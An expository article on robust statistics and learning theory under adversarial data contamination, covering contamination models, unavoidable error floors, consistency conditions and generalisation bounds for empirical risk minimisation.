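# Learning from adversarially contaminated training data: generalisation bounds, consistency, and what is open for ranking and structured prediction

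## What does it mean to learn when an adversary has chosen part of the training data?

In statistics and theoretical computer science, learning from adversarially contaminated data means learning from a training set in which an adversary has chosen some of the examples. The learning algorithm does not know which ones, but its output must perform well on new data that the adversary has not touched. The theory concerns how good that output can be in the worst case over the adversary's possible choices.

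Suppose a website learns to recommend films from reviews, each of which pairs a description of a viewer and a film with a verdict, "like" or "dislike". A distributor opens a few hundred accounts and posts fake reviews to promote a film. The site cannot tell the fake reviews from the genuine ones, so it trains on all of them. Its recommendations are then judged only by real viewers' verdicts, which means that the test data are clean even though the training data are partly corrupt. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) lists attacks of this kind, in which a small fraction of fake data degrades a learned model, among the practical motives for the field. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) describes another example, an election count in which every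 constituency reports its vote shares to a central office and a few report rigged ones.

A guarantee against adversarial corruption is useful even when there is no adversary. A bound that holds for the worst possible corruption of 10% of the data also holds when a broken sensor or a careless annotator corrupts 10% of it.

### The vocabulary of learning

The sample is the set of n training examples, say 100 reviews. In the clean case, they are independent draws from one unknown distribution D. The hypothesis class is the set of rules under consideration, for example all rules of the form "this viewer will like the film if it is a comedy and runs under two hours". A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 1 to a mistake and 0 otherwise. A rule's risk is its expected loss on a new clean example, so with this loss a rule that misjudges 7% of genuine viewers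 has risk 0.07. Its excess risk is 0.02 if the best rule in the class has risk 0.05.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the training sample. It counts errors on the fake reviews the same as errors on the real ones, so if one rule gets 4 of the 100 reviews wrong and every other rule gets more wrong, ERM returns that rule.

The VC dimension measures how rich a class of binary classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that predict "like" for every film shorter than some cut-off and "dislike" for the rest have VC dimension 1. They can label a single film either way, but no cut-off gives "like" to the longer of two films and "dislike" to the shorter. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3. Most of the bounds for classifiers use the VC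 dimension instead of the number of hypotheses because an infinite class can have a small VC dimension.

A finite-sample bound is a guarantee that holds with a stated probability at a stated sample size. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a simple one for clean data. Suppose the class is finite, with |H| hypotheses, and one of them is exactly right. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm that always returns a hypothesis fitting all of its

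n = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples ends up with risk at most ε. The words "probably approximately correct", or PAC, refer to δ and ε in turn. For rules that join conditions on 20 yes-or-no attributes with "and", |H| is 3 to the power 20, since each attribute can appear, appear negated or be absent. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula asks for 532 examples.

A single fake review can break that guarantee. The standard algorithm for this class starts with every possible condition and removes each one that some liked film violates. On clean data it never removes a true condition. But a fake "like" for a film that violates all the true conditions removes them all, and the algorithm never restores them, however many genuine reviews it sees. ERM is less sensitive to fake reviews because it minimises the number of mistakes instead of requiring a perfect fit.

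An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. The median of n clean draws from a normal distribution is a consistent estimate of the centre, with an error of order 1/√n. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that if an adversary may alter a fraction η of the values, the median's error is of order η + 1/√n. The η term does not shrink as n grows, and in general no other estimator avoids this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls even the mildest standard contamination model "quite pessimistic" because it rules out consistent estimation at any constant η.

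The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The distance is also the probability that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other when the two draws are arranged to agree as often as possible. So a distance of η means, roughly, that altering a fraction η of the draws can turn a sample from one distribution into a sample from the other.

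### What the adversary may do

The contamination models all let the adversary control a fraction η of the data. They differ in when the adversary must commit to its contamination and whether it can remove clean examples of its choice.

Huber contamination is the mildest of these models. The adversary picks one distribution Q in advance. Each example then comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − η and from Q with probability η, so the whole sample comes from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηQ.

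Malicious noise also selects the examples to corrupt at random, but the replacements no longer have to come from a fixed Q. For each example in turn, with probability η, the adversary may replace it with any input and any label. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

In the total variation model, the adversary replaces D with any distribution D′ within total variation distance η, and the sample consists of independent draws from D′. This adversary can selectively thin out the clean data by moving probability away from examples that would hinder its attack.

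Nasty noise is the strongest of the four. The adversary sees the entire clean sample, chooses about ηn of the examples and replaces them with whatever it likes. Statisticians call this strong contamination. The number of corrupted examples follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn in the original definition and is at most ηn in the statistical one. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) contrasts this with purely additive models, where the missing clean points are lost at random. Under nasty noise, the adversary inspects the clean points' values before choosing which to discard.

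In the label-only version, the adversary may change the labels but not the inputs. This is usually called nasty classification noise if the adversary acts after seeing the sample, and is called agnostic noise if it fixes a corrupted labelling rule beforehand. Blanc (2026) points out in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that some work on agnostic noise measures mistakes against the original clean labels and some against the corrupted ones. Only the clean-label definition matches the film site's problem.

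Suppose the site collects 100 reviews, η = 0.1, and 15 of the 100 clean reviews are of one film and are all favourable. The adversary wants the site to conclude that people dislike the film. The table shows what each adversary can achieve, with average counts where chance is involved.

| Model | When the adversary commits | Can it remove clean reviews of its choice? | Reviews of the film in the training set |
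|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | before the draw | no | 13.5 likes, 10 dislikes |
| Malicious | one example at a time | no | 13.5 likes, 10 dislikes |
| Total variation | before the draw | yes, by shifting probability | 5 likes, 10 dislikes |
| Nasty | after seeing all 100 | yes | 5 likes, 10 dislikes |
| Label-only (nasty classification) | after seeing all 100 | no, but it can flip their labels | 5 likes, 10 dislikes |

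A learner that takes a majority vote on this film usually still gets the right label under Huber contamination and malicious noise. With the same η, it fails in the other three cases, because each corruption there removes a correct vote as well as adding a wrong one.

A nasty adversary gains from seeing the sample before corrupting it, which the example does not show. Suppose the catalogue has thousands of obscure films, so any given one is unlikely to appear among 100 reviews. The nasty adversary sees which films appear and corrupts ten of those reviews. A total variation adversary has to spread its tenth of the probability over the catalogue in advance. The label-only adversary can also look first, but it cannot invent a review of a film that nobody reviewed.

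The models therefore cannot be fully ranked by strength. Huber contamination is the weakest, since a malicious adversary can always ignore what it sees and draw from a fixed Q, and nasty noise is the strongest. Malicious noise and total variation contamination lie between them. The usual order puts total variation higher, although only a malicious adversary can react to earlier examples; a total variation adversary can instead delete data, which a malicious one cannot.

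An adversary is oblivious if it chooses its corruption before the sample is drawn, and adaptive if it sees the sample first. Malicious noise is partly adaptive. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for a given type of corruption the two adversaries have the same power, up to a polynomial increase in the sample size. Given an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary, the learner can handle the adaptive one by collecting a much larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. The adaptive adversary does not know which examples will be kept, so it gains little from tailoring its corruption to the full sample. For some tasks the larger sample is unavoidable, but adaptivity does not raise the error that a learner with enough data can reach.

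Deletion is harder to neutralise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that the answer depends on whether the learner must handle every input distribution or only one fixed in advance. With a fixed distribution and limited computing time, nasty noise can be far harder than malicious noise.

The word "oblivious" has a narrower meaning in some of the regression literature. There the adversary adds errors to the numerical labels, and these errors must be statistically independent of the inputs, which makes the adversary much weaker. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, note that consistent estimation is still possible against it even when most of the labels are corrupt. A theorem about "oblivious contamination" in regression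 does not carry over to Huber contamination, although both adversaries act without seeing the sample.

In Huber's model the number of contaminated points is random, so the adversary may control more than half of the sample. The chance is tiny, but Bateni and Dalalyan show that it makes the worst-case expected error infinite whenever the possible values of the unknown quantity are unbounded. This is one reason why bounds in this field tend to hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" instead of on average.

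Two other problems have similar names. In random label noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η below one half. This noise averages out, and many efficient algorithms have versions that reach any desired accuracy despite it. In work on adversarial examples, the training set is clean and the adversary perturbs the input at test time, so a defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other.

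### Where the models came from

The word "robustness" seems to have entered statistics with a 1953 article by George Box, according to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003). Tukey introduced the first contamination model in 1960. He mixed a standard normal distribution with a share of another normal three times as wide, and traced how the usual estimates of centre and spread deteriorated as that share grew from zero to one half. Huber allowed the contaminating distribution to be arbitrary in 1964 and turned to total variation distance in 1965. For decades, statisticians mostly worked with measures such as the breakdown point, the smallest contaminated fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is one half for the median but practically zero for the mean, because a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*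 (2026) describes a modern shift towards non-asymptotic analysis, which gives finite-sample bounds.

Computer scientists came to the problem separately. Valiant introduced malicious noise in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), one year after he defined PAC learning. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), developed general methods for bounding the error rate that any algorithm can tolerate when the adversary has unlimited computing power and access to the whole history of the learner's computation. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz added nasty noise in 2002.

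A computational problem brought the two traditions together. Statisticians had long had an estimator that copes well with contamination in many dimensions, the Tukey median of 1975, but computing it is NP-hard in general. The easy substitutes do badly. For example, the error from taking the median of each coordinate separately can grow with the square root of the dimension d. In 2016 two groups (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart; and Lai, Rao and Vempala) published the first efficient robust estimators for means and covariances in high dimensions, and a large literature followed. Some older questions stayed open longer. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz had left a gap between the best known guarantee against nasty noise and the best known lower bound for learners that may randomise their predictions, which Blanc closed in April 2026.

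## How much error is unavoidable, and when does more data remove it?

Suppose a laboratory takes readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a Huber adversary supplies 5% of the data. With infinitely many readings, the laboratory would know the contaminated distribution perfectly but still could not work out the mean exactly, because clean distributions with different means could have produced the same contaminated distribution.

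### Two explanations for the same data

Let P₁ and P₂ be two possible clean distributions, with densities p₁ and p₂, whose total variation distance is η/(1 − η). If the truth is P₁, the adversary adds points wherever p₂ exceeds p₁, in proportion to the excess. If the truth is P₂, it adds points wherever p₁ exceeds p₂. Either way, the training data end up with the density

(1 − η) · max(p₁, p₂).

The excess of p₂ over p₁ has total mass η/(1 − η). Multiplying by 1 − η gives η, which is exactly the share the adversary controls. If P₁ and P₂ are closer than η/(1 − η), the adversary needs only part of its share and can fill the rest with the same arbitrary data in both cases.

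The two samples now have the same distribution, so any estimator's output has the same distribution on both. If the parameters of P₁ and P₂ are a distance Δ apart, no estimate can be less than Δ/2 from both. For at least one of the two distributions, the error is therefore at least Δ/2 with probability at least one half. This holds for every sample size n, so more data does not help.

The largest gap that an adversary can hide in this way is called the modulus of continuity. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that in any estimation problem the worst-case error is at least of the order of the larger of this modulus and the clean-data error. The modulus depends on the problem as well as on η. For finding the main directions of variation in a data set, for example, the modulus is of order η/λ, where λ measures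 how strongly those directions stand out, so the same contamination causes more error when they stand out less.

For the laboratory, the total variation distance between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Setting this equal to 0.05/0.95 gives Δ/2 ≈ 0.066. The average of n clean readings has a standard error of 1/√n, which falls to 0.066 at about 230 readings. Beyond a few thousand readings, collecting more barely reduces the error.

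The median does as well as this floor allows. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the fake readings far out on one side, which moves the median to the point x at which (1 − η)Φ(x) = 1/2. This is the same equation as before, so x is again 0.066. In a finite sample the median also has a random error of about 1.3/√n, or 0.013 at 10,000 readings.

A total variation adversary, who can also remove some of the clean data, can hide roughly twice as large a difference. Whether the true distribution is P₁ or P₂, the adversary can move it a distance η towards the other, so both can lead to the same contaminated distribution when they start 2η apart. The error floor x then solves Φ(x) = 1/2 + η, and the median again matches it with unlimited data.

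| η | Floor, Huber contamination | Floor, total variation contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 0.524 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 1.282 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

### Many dimensions

In d dimensions there is no obvious middle value, so Tukey's median uses the deepest point instead. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through it. The centre of a normal distribution has depth 1/2, and a point far from the centre has depth near zero.

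A short calculation bounds how far the adversary can push the deepest point from the true centre. The clean data alone give the true centre a depth of at least (1 − η)/2. For a point at distance r from the centre, only a share Φ(−r) of the clean distribution lies on the side facing away from the centre, so even if the adversary puts all its points there, the depth is at most (1 − η)Φ(−r) + η. The deepest point must be at least as deep as the true centre, so r ≤ 0.132 when η = 0.05. This bound is twice the one-dimensional floor and does not depend on d. It goes to infinity as η approaches 1/3, which is the highest breakdown point that Tukey's median attains.

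With finite data, Chen and colleagues proved that for η < 1/5 the squared error is at most a constant times

max(d/n, η²) + log(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and that no estimator can improve on the rate max(d/n, η²) by more than a constant factor. The error itself is therefore of order √(d/n) + η. The first term is sampling error, the price of having the observed share of points in every half-space close to its true value at once. Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which is where the d comes from.

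Taking the median of each coordinate separately does worse, because one set of fake points in a far corner shifts every coordinate by 0.066. In 100 dimensions the total shift is 0.66. Tukey's median keeps the clean-data error rate with up to order √(nd) corrupted points, while the coordinate-wise median keeps it with only order √n. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 1,000 corrupted points against 100, ignoring constants. Polynomial-time estimators come close to the accuracy of Tukey's median.

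All this relies on the normal distribution's thin tails. Suppose the laboratory knows only that the variance is at most 1. Then perhaps every clean reading is 0, or perhaps 5.3% of them are about 4.5 and the rest are 0. The means are 0 and 0.236, and the total variation distance is small enough for a 5% Huber adversary to make the two cases look the same. The floor is now at least 0.118. For small η it is of order √η instead of η, a large difference when contamination is rare: at η = 0.01, √η is 0.1. In d dimensions the optimal rate for a covariance matrix Σ, as Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, state it, is

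√(Tr Σ / n) + √(‖Σ‖ η),

where Tr Σ is the total variance and ‖Σ‖ the variance in the most variable direction. When every direction has variance 1, this is √(d/n) + √η.

Between these cases, the contamination term depends on which moments of the clean distribution are finite. If the p-th moment is finite, the term in one dimension is of order η^(1 − 1/p), which is √η for p = 2 and η^(3/4) for p = 4. The exponent approaches 1 as p grows. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) gives estimators that achieve the best applicable rate without needing p as an input. They start from a rough guess, such as the median of a separate part of the data, and correct it with an average that gives less weight to distant points. The correction matters because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean even when the data are clean. With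 the median as the starting guess and enough downweighting, the estimator also keeps the median's breakdown point of 1/2.

### Close to one half

No method that must return a single answer can tolerate η ≥ 1/2 in general. An adversary who controls half the data can simulate a complete clean sample from a different distribution, and the learner cannot tell which half is genuine. The learner can still output a short list of candidates, one of which is right, or use a small set of verified examples to choose among them.

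Most theorems keep η away from 1/2 by some fixed margin. In October 2026, Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, removed the margin for nasty noise. When the normal noise has variance 1 in each direction, the best possible expected squared error is, up to constants, the larger of

d / (n(1 − 2η)) and η² log(e/(1 − 2η)).

The sampling term is the error a learner would have with only n(1 − 2η) clean points. With 450 of 1,000 points corrupted, for instance, the effective sample size is 100. The proof shows why each corrupted point reduces the effective sample size by two. It sets aside n(1 − 2η) of the clean points. Given these points, the adversary draws a second plausible mean and replaces ηn of the other points with draws around it. The remaining ηn genuine points and the ηn fake ones are then symmetric. The learner cannot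 tell which of the two means is true, so only the points set aside are useful.

The contamination term goes to infinity as η approaches 1/2, but only logarithmically, as the last rows of the table above suggest. In high dimensions, the loss of effective sample size can be the bigger problem. Prior knowledge reduces only the sampling term. If the learner knows that at most s coordinates of the mean are non-zero, d in that term shrinks to about s log(ed/s).

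### Heavy tails without an adversary

Extreme values can also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. The heavy-tailed model covers this case, and the learner can assume only that a few moments are finite. The difficulty is keeping the probability of a bad estimate small. With n samples, variance 1 and an allowed failure probability of δ, the ordinary average can guarantee an error of only about 1/√(nδ), whereas better estimators achieve about √(log(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.001, these are about 32/√n and 2.6/√n.

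Researchers repeatedly found that methods built to handle adversarial contamination also gave high-confidence estimates on clean data, and vice versa. Cherapanamjeri and Lee proved a general result that explains the first direction. Suppose a deterministic estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 9/10 even when an adversary may alter a constant fraction η < 0.1 of the sample. Then, on n clean draws, the same estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn), for a constant c > 0. This holds for any estimation problem with independent draws, regardless of how the estimator works.

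In the proof, a sample is safe if the estimator still gives an acceptable answer after any ηn changes to it. By assumption, at least 9/10 of samples are safe. By a classical result for independent draws, if a set of samples has probability at least 9/10, all but an exponentially small share of all samples lie within ηn changes of some member of the set. The estimator gives an acceptable answer on every sample that close to a safe one. The estimator has to be deterministic, because one that gave up at random 5% of the time could meet the original condition but not the conclusion.

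Optimal robust estimators of means, covariances and regression coefficients are therefore also optimal under heavy tails, at least when η is constant and the permitted failure probability is exponentially small. The converse is false. Cherapanamjeri and Lee constructed a mean estimator that is optimal under heavy tails but useful against an adversary only if an earlier step has removed almost all the harmful outliers. So a proof that a method handles heavy tails does not show that it withstands an attack. Median-of-means, a standard remedy for heavy tails, needs a separate analysis under contamination.

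### When the corrupted share shrinks

Restoring consistency requires an assumption that weakens the adversary. The simplest is that η goes to zero as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues show that this is necessary and sufficient in most of the problems they study, provided the clean problem is itself consistent.

The assumption is reasonable if the attacker can corrupt only a fixed number of points. Three hundred fake reviews are 3% of a sample of 10,000 but 0.03% of a million. The corrupted fraction η still shrinks to zero if the number of corrupted points grows more slowly than n. For normally distributed data, up to about √(nd) corrupted points do not worsen the rate, which is about 10,000 for a million points in 100 dimensions. If the learner can assume only a bounded covariance, the limit falls to about d, or 100 in the same example, because beyond that √η exceeds √(d/n). If the attacker's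 accounts multiply in step with the genuine ones, η stays constant and the error floor remains.

### Regression outliers and what the adversary can see

In linear regression each example consists of covariates x (the inputs) and a numerical response y, with y = x·β plus noise, and the task is to estimate the coefficients β. Under the oblivious contamination of the regression literature, the adversary alters only the responses and cannot tailor its errors to the covariates. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved that the squared error is then of order

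d / ((1 − η)² n),

which goes to zero for every η below 1. With 90% of the responses corrupted, the learner needs about 100 times as much data as it would with clean responses, but it does get there.

The one-dimensional case shows how β can be recovered when only a minority of the responses are uncorrupted. Dividing each response by its covariate x gives β plus (noise + outlier)/x. If x is equally likely to be positive or negative and the adversary did not see it, an outlier of +1,000 pushes the ratio above β as often as below. The outliers then add scatter but no bias, and the median of the ratios converges to β. In d dimensions, d'Orsi and colleagues repeat this for each coordinate, subtract the estimate and start again on fresh data. They also analyse a more standard method, which minimises the Huber loss. This loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits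 the influence of any single response.

The theorem extends beyond normal covariates, but the information about each coefficient must be spread over many examples. If only a dozen examples have a non-zero value for some covariate, outliers could spoil all of them and leave no evidence about that covariate's coefficient.

A sensor that fails at unpredictable times produces errors that are independent of the covariates, but the errors in fake reviews depend on them because one person chooses both the description of the film and the verdict. If the adversary controls both covariates and responses, the optimal error for normal data goes back to √(d/n) + η. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* draws this contrast and attributes the tolerance for large η to the clean covariates.

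The model in that 2025 paper also makes the outliers independent of the covariates, however, and most of the benefit comes from there. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, kept the covariates clean but let each corrupted response depend on its own covariates. Chance still decides which responses the adversary gets. For noise of variance 1, the best possible error is of order

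√(d/n) + η / √log(nη²/d + e).

The error from contamination goes to zero as n grows, even at constant η, a result that overturned a published lower bound. The estimator relies on examples with large covariates, which robust methods usually discard. In one dimension, contamination can shift the typical response at a given x by an amount of order η, which shifts the estimated slope by about η/|x|. Keeping only examples with |x| above a threshold t therefore reduces the error to about η/t. But normal covariates rarely take large values, so t can grow only like √log n. At η = 0.1 in one dimension, a million examples reduce the contamination term by a factor of about 3, and a trillion reduce it by a factor of about 5. Covariates with heavier tails give faster rates. In high dimensions, the optimal estimator has to search over all directions, and there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm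 can achieve error below order η.

| What the adversary controls | Best error, up to constants | Consistent at constant η? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates and responses of a random share η | √(d/n) + η | no |
| Any ηn responses of its choice | √(d/n) + η | no |
| A random share η of responses, knowing their covariates | √(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e) | yes, very slowly |
| A share η of responses, not knowing the covariates | √(d/n)/(1 − η) | yes, even for η near 1 |

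The only difference between the second and third rows is that the adversary in the third row cannot choose which responses to corrupt. An adversary that can choose can concentrate on the examples with large covariates, which the learner would otherwise rely on.

### Outliers that carry the same noise

In mean-shift contamination, the adversary can shift a data point by any amount but cannot remove its noise. A clean data point is the true mean μ plus normal noise, and a corrupted one is a value the adversary picks plus the same kind of noise. The model comes from large-scale hypothesis testing, where a geneticist may compute thousands of test scores. Most scores vary around a common baseline, and real effects shift the rest by unknown amounts.

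Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, found that the baseline can be estimated consistently exactly when the clean points outnumber the shifted ones by a margin that grows faster than √n. More data can therefore drive the error to zero even when a constant 49% of the points are shifted. But under Huber contamination at 49%, the error never falls below 2.06 standard deviations.

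The explanation uses the characteristic function, which records the strength and phase of a distribution at each frequency ω. Adding independent noise to a value multiplies the value's characteristic function by the noise's. The learner knows the noise distribution, so it can divide by the noise's characteristic function to recover that of the underlying values, a share 1 − η of which equal μ exactly. The adversary can change this function by at most 2η at any frequency. If two candidate means are ε apart, the difference between their phases grows with ω until the phases are opposite and the characteristic functions differ by 2. To hide that difference, the adversary would need 4η ≥ 2, which is impossible for η below 1/2.

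Normal noise weakens high frequencies, leaving a signal of strength exp(−ω²/2) at frequency ω. To reach a small error ε, the learner has to use frequencies of order η/ε, so it needs a number of samples exponential in (η/ε)². Halving the error therefore means raising the sample size to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 points to about a trillion. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) extends the result to d dimensions with a polynomial-time algorithm, for η up to 0.49, but the exponential dependence on accuracy remains.

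Other kinds of noise can require far fewer samples. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) showed that the sample size depends on how large the noise's characteristic function is at the useful frequencies. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak, about dη²/ε⁴ samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. For noise uniform on an interval, about 1/ε are enough in one dimension. But for some noise distributions, such as the one with density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², the characteristic function is zero above a certain frequency. The adversary then only has to make the two candidates match at low frequencies, and no amount of data can reduce the error below a certain level.

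The method requires knowing the exact shape of the noise, and the outliers must have the same noise. This is plausible for genetic test scores that come from one procedure, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to give the outliers that noise.

### Sources of known and unequal quality

A learner often knows that some of its data are more reliable. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, gave each example i its own probability η_i of corruption, which the learner knows at least to within a constant factor. Write N(t) for the number of examples whose rate is at most t. For values in a bounded range, the best squared error is of order

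min over t of ( 1/N(t) + t² ).

The optimal strategy is to pick a threshold t, average the examples whose corruption rate is at most t, and discard the rest. Suppose 1,000 readings come from an audited source with a 1% corruption rate and 9,000 from an open one with a 20% rate. Using all the readings gives an error of order √(1/10,000 + 0.04), or 0.20. Discarding the 90% that come from the open source reduces this to √(1/1,000 + 0.0001), or 0.033.

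Consistency follows if, for every threshold t above zero, the number of examples with corruption rates below t keeps growing, even if the average corruption rate does not fall. A small trusted set combined with a large untrusted one is a special case. With 200 fully trusted readings and a million with a corruption rate of 40%, the trusted readings alone give an error of about 0.07, and adding the other million reduces it by at most a constant factor.

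For normal data in d dimensions, 1/N(t) becomes d/N(t), and there is a gap of √d between the best known upper and lower bounds on the squared error. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that the less reliable examples may be somewhat useful there. They propose a version of Tukey's median that weights each example by its reliability, but nobody has yet proved that it closes the gap.

### Untrusted batches

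Data often arrive in batches, one from each phone, hospital or account, and it is then natural to suppose that a fraction η of the batches are untrustworthy while the others are entirely clean. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced this model with the example of a phone keyboard that learns what people mean by a mistyped word. Each user supplies too little data to learn from alone, and some may be trying to embarrass the company. Suppose each batch contains b independent draws from the same unknown distribution over K outcomes. Qiao and Valiant proved that the best possible error in total variation distance is of order

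η/√b,

even with infinitely many batches and even if the adversary writes its batches after seeing the honest ones.

The √b follows from the indistinguishability argument. The adversary contaminates whole batches, so it can make one distribution over batches look like another if the two are within about η of each other. If two distributions over single outcomes differ by a small distance a, the distributions over batches of b draws differ by about a√b. The adversary can therefore hide a difference between single-outcome distributions only up to about η/√b.

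Estimating the bias of a nearly fair coin is a simple example. With η = 0.05 and one toss per batch, the floor is about 0.026. With 100 tosses per batch, the share of heads in an honest batch is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.05, so the floor is 0.066 standard deviations, or 0.0033. With 10,000 tosses per batch, it is 0.00033. Adding batches reduces only the sampling error, and about (K + b)/η² batches are enough to reach the floor. Lowering the floor requires more data from each source.

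Qiao and Valiant's algorithms reach an error of η/√b but take time exponential in either K or b. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) uses a slightly larger error target, η√(log(1/η)/b).

The error vanishes as the batch size b grows only if the honest sources have the same distribution. If their distributions may differ from the target by up to γ, Qiao and Valiant's lower bound includes a term of order γ that neither larger batches nor more of them can remove. This term could easily dominate in their typing example, since people type differently. Later work has relaxed other parts of the model. According to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, Jain and Orlitsky extended it in 2020 to classification and to some continuous distributions, and a 2026 paper estimates means in many dimensions when even the honest batches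 have different means and contain some corrupted points. In ranking, the error in the items' scores can likewise vanish even when a constant share of the voters is hostile.

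## Which generalisation bounds survive contamination?

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a rule can do on new data than it did in training. Some proofs of such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training averages are close to true averages for all hypotheses in a class at once. These proofs still work when the training data are contaminated, but the bounds they give are modestly looser. Other proofs rely on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution, so the test example could just as well have been one of the training examples. Contamination can make these proofs fail completely.

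### A bound for empirical risk minimisation

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and a nasty adversary replaces ηn of the n training examples. For each hypothesis h, write R(h) for its risk, C(h) for its average loss on the clean sample and T(h) for its average loss on the corrupted one. The learner can compute only T. Each replacement changes the total loss by at most 1, so C(h) and T(h) differ by at most η. Let Δ, the uniform deviation, be the largest difference between C(h) and R(h) over the whole class. If ERM returns g and the best hypothesis in the class is h*, then:

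1. R(g) ≤ C(g) + Δ, by the definition of Δ.
2. C(g) ≤ T(g) + η, because the adversary made at most ηn replacements.
3. T(g) ≤ T(h*), because ERM minimises T.
4. T(h*) ≤ C(h*) + η, for the same reason as step 2.
5. C(h*) ≤ R(h*) + Δ, by the definition of Δ.

Together these give

R(g) ≤ R(h*) + 2η + 2Δ.

The adversary may tailor its corruption to the sample, and g depends on the result. Neither matters, because the bounds on the differences hold for every hypothesis at once. And since Δ involves only clean data, the ordinary theory applies to it. By a classical inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, a class of VC dimension d satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

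Δ ≤ √( (8/n) · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ).

For a million examples, d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.033. If η = 0.05, the excess risk is then at most 0.10 + 0.066, or about 0.17. With a hundred million examples the bound falls to 0.108, and it never goes below 0.10.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) explains the factor of two when some rule in the class is exactly right. That rule makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample, so ERM makes no more than that. But ERM's mistakes may all fall on genuine examples, and it may also be wrong about the ηn genuine examples that the adversary removed, for a total of 2ηn. For some classes, no deterministic rule can guarantee an error below 2η, although randomised rules can.

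*Robust classification via MOM minimization* (Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu, 2018) shows that ERM keeps its clean-data rate if the number of outliers is at most n times that rate. With a rate of order √(d/n), n = 1,000,000 examples and d = 10, that is about 3,000 outliers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Losses with no upper limit

Step 2 fails if a single example can have an arbitrarily large loss. This matters in practice because minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so practitioners instead minimise a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label (1 or −1) and f(x) is a score whose sign is the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the hinge loss grows without limit as the score moves further from zero.

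One outlier can then ruin the classifier. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine examples, each with either x = 1 and label 1 or x = −1 and label −1, and the score is tx for some number t. Any t of at least 1 gives zero loss on these examples. Now the adversary adds one example with x = 1,000,000 and label −1. Its loss at t = 1 is 1,000,001, which exceeds the genuine examples' total loss at t = 0. The minimum moves to t = −0.000001, where the classifier labels only the outlier correctly. Under the 0–1 loss, ERM would have kept t positive and misclassified only the outlier.

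The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme responses but not that of extreme inputs. Lecué and colleagues note that deleting suspicious points before training can bias the estimate by removing genuine extreme values, and can miss a small cluster of wrong labels in the middle of the data.

Median-of-means is a more systematic remedy. It divides the sample at random into K equal blocks, averages the loss within each block and takes the median of the K averages. Each corrupted example affects at most one block, so most blocks are clean if K > 2ηn. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, the learner needs more than 200 blocks, for example 250 blocks of 40 examples each.

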